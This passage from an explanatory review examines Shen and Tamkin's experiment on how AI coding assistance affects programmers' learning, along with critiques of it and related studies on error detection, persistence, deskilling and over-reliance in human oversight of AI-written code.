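| AI delegation | had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
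| Hybrid code-explanation | asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation-then-comprehension | had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups include 24 of the 26 people in the AI group. One person's recording was unavailable, and the paper doesn't account for the other person.

Half of the 24 used one of the three low-scoring patterns and averaged about 33%. Shen and Tamkin associate these patterns with *cognitive offloading*, letting a tool do thinking that one would otherwise do oneself. The other half averaged about 69%, slightly above the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these averages don't establish that programmers lose nothing if they ask for explanations. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, or more interested in Trio. The comparison with the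 control group is also between the most engaged AI users and everyone who worked without AI, engaged or not.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of competitive programmers, Yao (2026) calls the split between patterns "descriptive" for this reason. Anthropic also disclaims a causal link in its post, but the experiment's abstract implies one by stating that three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes".

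Another problem is that the groups are small. Only two people followed the highest-scoring pattern, so a change of 20 percentage points in one person's score would move their average by 10.

In a separate analysis, people who devoted a larger share of their queries to debugging tended to score lower (correlation −0.41, p = 0.043), which gives some support to the low score for iterative debugging. But this was one of four correlations the researchers reported, and testing several makes it more likely that one p-value falls below 0.05 by chance. They also labeled only nine queries in the whole AI group as debugging. Causation could also run the other way, since people struggling with Trio have more errors to ask about.

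Researchers could separate these explanations through random assignment. For example, they could give one group an assistant that explains concepts but does not write code, and another group one that does both.

### Objections to the design and the conclusions

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task they hand to AI, but he disputes the result on speed. Nine AI users retyped the assistant's code by hand, and four more mixed retyping with pasting. Goedecke calculates that the AI group was about 25% faster excluding the people who retyped. Retyping did waste time without noticeably improving quiz scores. But removing slow AI users while keeping slow control participants biases the comparison in AI's favor. The 25% is better understood as a hint of how much time a tool that inserts code directly might save.

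Goedecke also questions the use of GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the paper appeared. The assistant could write correct code for both tasks, which partly answers this objection, because a stronger model could not have improved much on that. However, a tool that needs less prompting might have changed how people behaved.

His third objection is that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much per task would need to complete a third more tasks to keep up. In this experiment, the AI group scored about 77% as high as the control group, so it would have needed to complete about 30% more tasks in the same time. Its average time would have allowed only about 9% more. The calculation is rough, because some participants already knew some of the answers and the time limit hides part of the time saved, but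 there is no sign in the data that completing more tasks would make up for learning less from each.

Graham Lee points out in *Opinionated Read* that other researchers could not easily repeat the experiment. Shen and Tamkin don't name the coding platform or give the assistant's full instructions, and they publish only sample quiz questions. Lee also noticed that the numbers in the table of participants didn't add up to 26 per group. The second version of the paper corrected typos in that table.

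Some of Lee's other criticisms are weaker. He argues that programmers with one to three years of experience worked much faster with AI without learning less. Only four people were in that category, two in each group, and the difference in their times was not significant. He also objects that the researchers didn't ask about experience with AI tools. They did ask participants to rate their familiarity with such tools, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure prompting skill.

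A post on the jenniferplusplus blog, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, raises a problem with the control group, which worked under time pressure in an unfamiliar editor that apparently lacked code completion, while the AI group could get syntax from the assistant. The blogger concludes that the study compared having tools with not having them. Web search and the added hints reduce this problem but don't remove it. The problem could have raised or lowered the control group's quiz scores, since time pressure may have hurt learning while the extra struggle may have helped it.

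Lee and the blogger both doubt that a quiz taken minutes after a task measures skill. Such a quiz tests what people have just seen, and the AI group might have caught up, or fallen further behind, a week later. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that skills form over months or years and that their session lasted about an hour. They suggest that future studies follow people for longer and test them with another task instead of the quiz.

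## What the experiment implies for human oversight of AI

Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions to test skills needed for *human oversight*, which means people checking AI output and correcting its errors. A person needs debugging skills to find out why AI-written code fails, code-reading skills to tell what it does, and a grasp of concepts to judge whether it uses a library as intended. Shen and Tamkin worry that workers who learn with AI will lack these skills when they have to supervise it.

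### The argument and what the experiment tested

Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People must catch errors in AI-written code, at least where mistakes are costly.
2. Catching them takes debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding.
3. People learn these skills partly by running into errors and fixing them.
4. AI assistance removes many of those errors.
5. Workers who learn with AI may therefore be less able to supervise it.

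The experiment directly supports only the claim that AI removes errors. It is less certain that the missing errors explain the lower quiz scores, because AI users also spent much less time writing code.

Shen and Tamkin assume that people will need to check AI's work, and they support this with two historical examples. Factory workers moved from manual labor to supervising robots, and accountants moved from calculations to tax strategy, but both remained responsible for the result. The paper's list of necessary skills comes from research on how computer science courses assess students rather than from studies of people supervising AI.

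The conclusion goes beyond what the quiz measured. The quiz's debugging questions came closest to oversight, but someone asked why a program fails already knows that it does, while a supervisor often has to notice the problem first.

### Do better programmers catch more errors?

Two later experiments tested whether people notice errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to write Python functions with a coding agent, a program that edits code directly. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants resolved just 28 of the 71 defects with usable results.

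Participants with more Python skill resolved more of the defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. These results support the premise that overseeing AI takes coding skill, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and skill was self-rated. The results also concern general fluency in Python, which takes much longer to acquire than a basic knowledge of one library.

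Participants were poor judges of their own checking, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a defect. A failed check seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether people find errors more easily in code they wrote themselves. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one Java method alone and another with a chat assistant. For a third method, they only read the task description. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's two methods and in a prepared solution to the third task.

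| Code | Planted errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Each of a participant's own methods contained four errors, so the difference between 88.5% and 80% amounts to about one extra error found for every three methods. Part of this advantage may be short-lived, because participants said they found 59% of the errors in their self-written code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they wrote with AI.

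The assistant also cut average programming time on these small tasks from almost 25 minutes to under 15. Participants then spent only half a minute longer searching for errors, but they still missed more of them. Oertel and colleagues planted these errors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well people find the mistakes that AI makes.

### The conjecture about coding agents

Participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used a chat assistant, which the researchers expected to harm learning less than an agent would. They reasoned that composing a question makes people think about the task, while an agent requires less participation from them. They called their result a likely "lower bound" on cognitive offloading.

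The experiment's data give this reasoning mixed support. People who repeatedly asked the AI assistant to fix or check their code scored even lower than those who had it write everything, despite interacting with it more, though both groups were very small.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to testing the conjecture. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a web-based variation on tic-tac-toe with either an agent or a chatbot. The agent edited the students' code directly. The chatbot gave only short explanations and generic snippets of up to five lines, so its users had to write most of the code themselves.

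Students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Agent users had produced more accurate websites in less time, but they scored much lower on the questions, with a Cohen's d above 0.80. They also rated their own understanding lower, yet preferred the agent.

In a final task, everyone extended their website using the limited chatbot. Former agent users did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues think this is because the agent had given its users better code to start from, but they understood it less well.

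In the experiment, students understood their code less when an agent wrote it than when they wrote most of it themselves. This doesn't establish that agents are worse for learning than the assistant in Shen and Tamkin's study, which could write complete solutions. Testing that would require a third group with such an assistant. The questions covered the students' own code, and a person can understand one program without learning a skill that transfers to the next.

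### Giving up sooner, and losing old skills

Shen and Tamkin studied people who had not yet acquired a skill. *Deskilling* means losing a skill one already had, so evidence that people fail to acquire a skill is not automatically evidence of deskilling.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people, using tasks that most adults have met before. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant while they worked on fractions or reading questions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more questions alone. Participants could skip any question without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

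| Experiment | People analyzed | Final questions solved: AI group, control | Final questions skipped: AI group, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimated the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that requirement by using the assistant. In the second experiment, the researchers selected people with an unaided pretest. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

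Liu and colleagues agree with Shen and Tamkin that using AI can leave people performing worse when they no longer have it and, like them, found that performance varied with how people used it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. The groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison can't establish that asking for hints prevents the harm.

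The experiments differ in what they can show about skill. A lower score on fractions after about 15 minutes probably doesn't mean that adults have lost the ability to do them. The control group had just practiced without help, while many AI users had not. Pay also didn't depend on correct answers, so some of the gap may exist because AI users were less willing to make an effort once the assistant was gone.

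A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined the risk of deskilling in the strict sense, the loss of a skill someone already has, among endoscopists who had been working with AI. These doctors, who inspect the colon with a camera, already used the skill at work, so the study is more relevant to experienced staff than the experiment, in which participants spent an hour with a new library. But the study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected the doctors' performance. Liu and colleagues count it among the largely correlational evidence.

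### What the authors recommend

Shen and Tamkin recommend that programmers stay mentally engaged when learning something new, by asking AI conceptual questions or requesting explanations along with code. They don't advise programmers to avoid AI, and they mention learning modes such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and the Learning and Explanatory modes in Claude Code. They urge particular care in safety-critical work.

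In its post, Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, also asks managers to consider systems and design choices that let engineers keep learning as they work. It suggests that even "getting painfully stuck" is probably important for mastering a skill.

The advice to ask for explanations rests mainly on usage patterns that participants chose for themselves. Of the 25 AI users whose recordings the researchers could review, 21 asked for at least one explanation, yet the AI group still scored lower overall. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six agent users who asked for an explanation of the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as the 25 who copied the task's requirements into their prompts (65%). Some students did both, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no sign that asking for an explanation is enough.

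The evidence is better for tools that limit the help they give. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial in which high school students practiced mathematics with GPT-4. According to Liu and colleagues, the students did worse when they later worked without it, but a version designed to guide them through the work partly reduced the harm. This result agrees with Shen and Tamkin's finding for learners, and the trial also tested guardrails, which their experiment did not. It doesn't show that the learning modes in coding products work equally well for professional programmers.

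### Does oversight still require coding skills?

One reply to the whole argument is that capable agents make such knowledge less necessary. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Claude Code writes 90% of Anthropic's code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that his team built Cowork, an agent that manages files, in about a week and a half, largely using Claude Code.

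Better agents could compensate for weaker checking. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people missed 11.5% of the errors in code they wrote themselves and 20% in code written with AI. If those rates applied elsewhere, an AI that made a little over 40% fewer errors than a human programmer would leave about the same number uncaught in the same amount of code. But companies also use agents to produce more code, and a few serious errors may matter more than the total.

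The reply is most convincing for details that a supervisor can look up. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect that remembering syntax will become less important than designing systems. The reply is less convincing for the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where the code broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case, and participants had to work out what the program should do.

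Overseeing AI-written code takes general programming ability, but the 2026 experiment measured knowledge of a single library. The experiment's relevance to oversight depends on whether programmers build general ability through many small episodes of learning like the one it studied. This is plausible, but none of these experiments followed programmers long enough to test it.

Agents also give people more than code to supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that developers need agents to be not just reliable but also bounded, observable and reversible before they give them more autonomy. Knowing Trio won't help a developer decide whether to let an agent delete a database, but a backup would limit the damage from a bad decision.

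### An earlier remedy for over-reliance

Shen had already studied how to help people at the moment they decide whether to trust a model. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), Reingold, Shen and Talati tested whether a second model that argued for the opposite answer would reduce *over-reliance*, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. The paper appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2024.

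Their 178 participants judged whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or written by someone paid to invent it. A model offered a prediction for every review and was wrong on eight of them. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of those eight wrong predictions that a participant accepted. They randomly assigned participants to see one of four kinds of advice:

- the prediction alone;
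- the prediction with highlighted words that supported it;
- the same prediction and highlights, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and supporting words;
- the prediction with words for and against it, all from the first model.

Participants who saw the second model's case relied less on wrong predictions than those who saw only supporting words (p < 0.001). They also relied on them less than people who saw evidence for and against from one model (p = 0.009), so the extra information alone probably doesn't explain the benefit. A one-sided explanation didn't increase over-reliance compared with a prediction with no explanation, though the researchers had expected it to.

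Overall accuracy did not change significantly. A participant who rejects one more wrong prediction without improving the total score must also have rejected one more correct prediction. A separate group of 45 people without AI help got 61% right, and none of the four kinds of advice produced a significantly different score. Participants who saw the second model's case agreed with the first model about as often as people who had never seen its predictions.

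Dissent therefore seems to have led people to rely on their own judgment, so its benefit depends on how good that judgment is. Reingold and colleagues tested only one task, and they chose reviews on which the two models disagreed. The main model was right on only 60% of those reviews. With a more accurate model, rejecting its advice more often could lower people's accuracy.

In programming, a second model could go beyond argument and write a test that the first model's code fails. This would make a silent defect visible, and participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues readily recognized visible defects. Someone would still have to decide whether the test described what the program was supposed to do.
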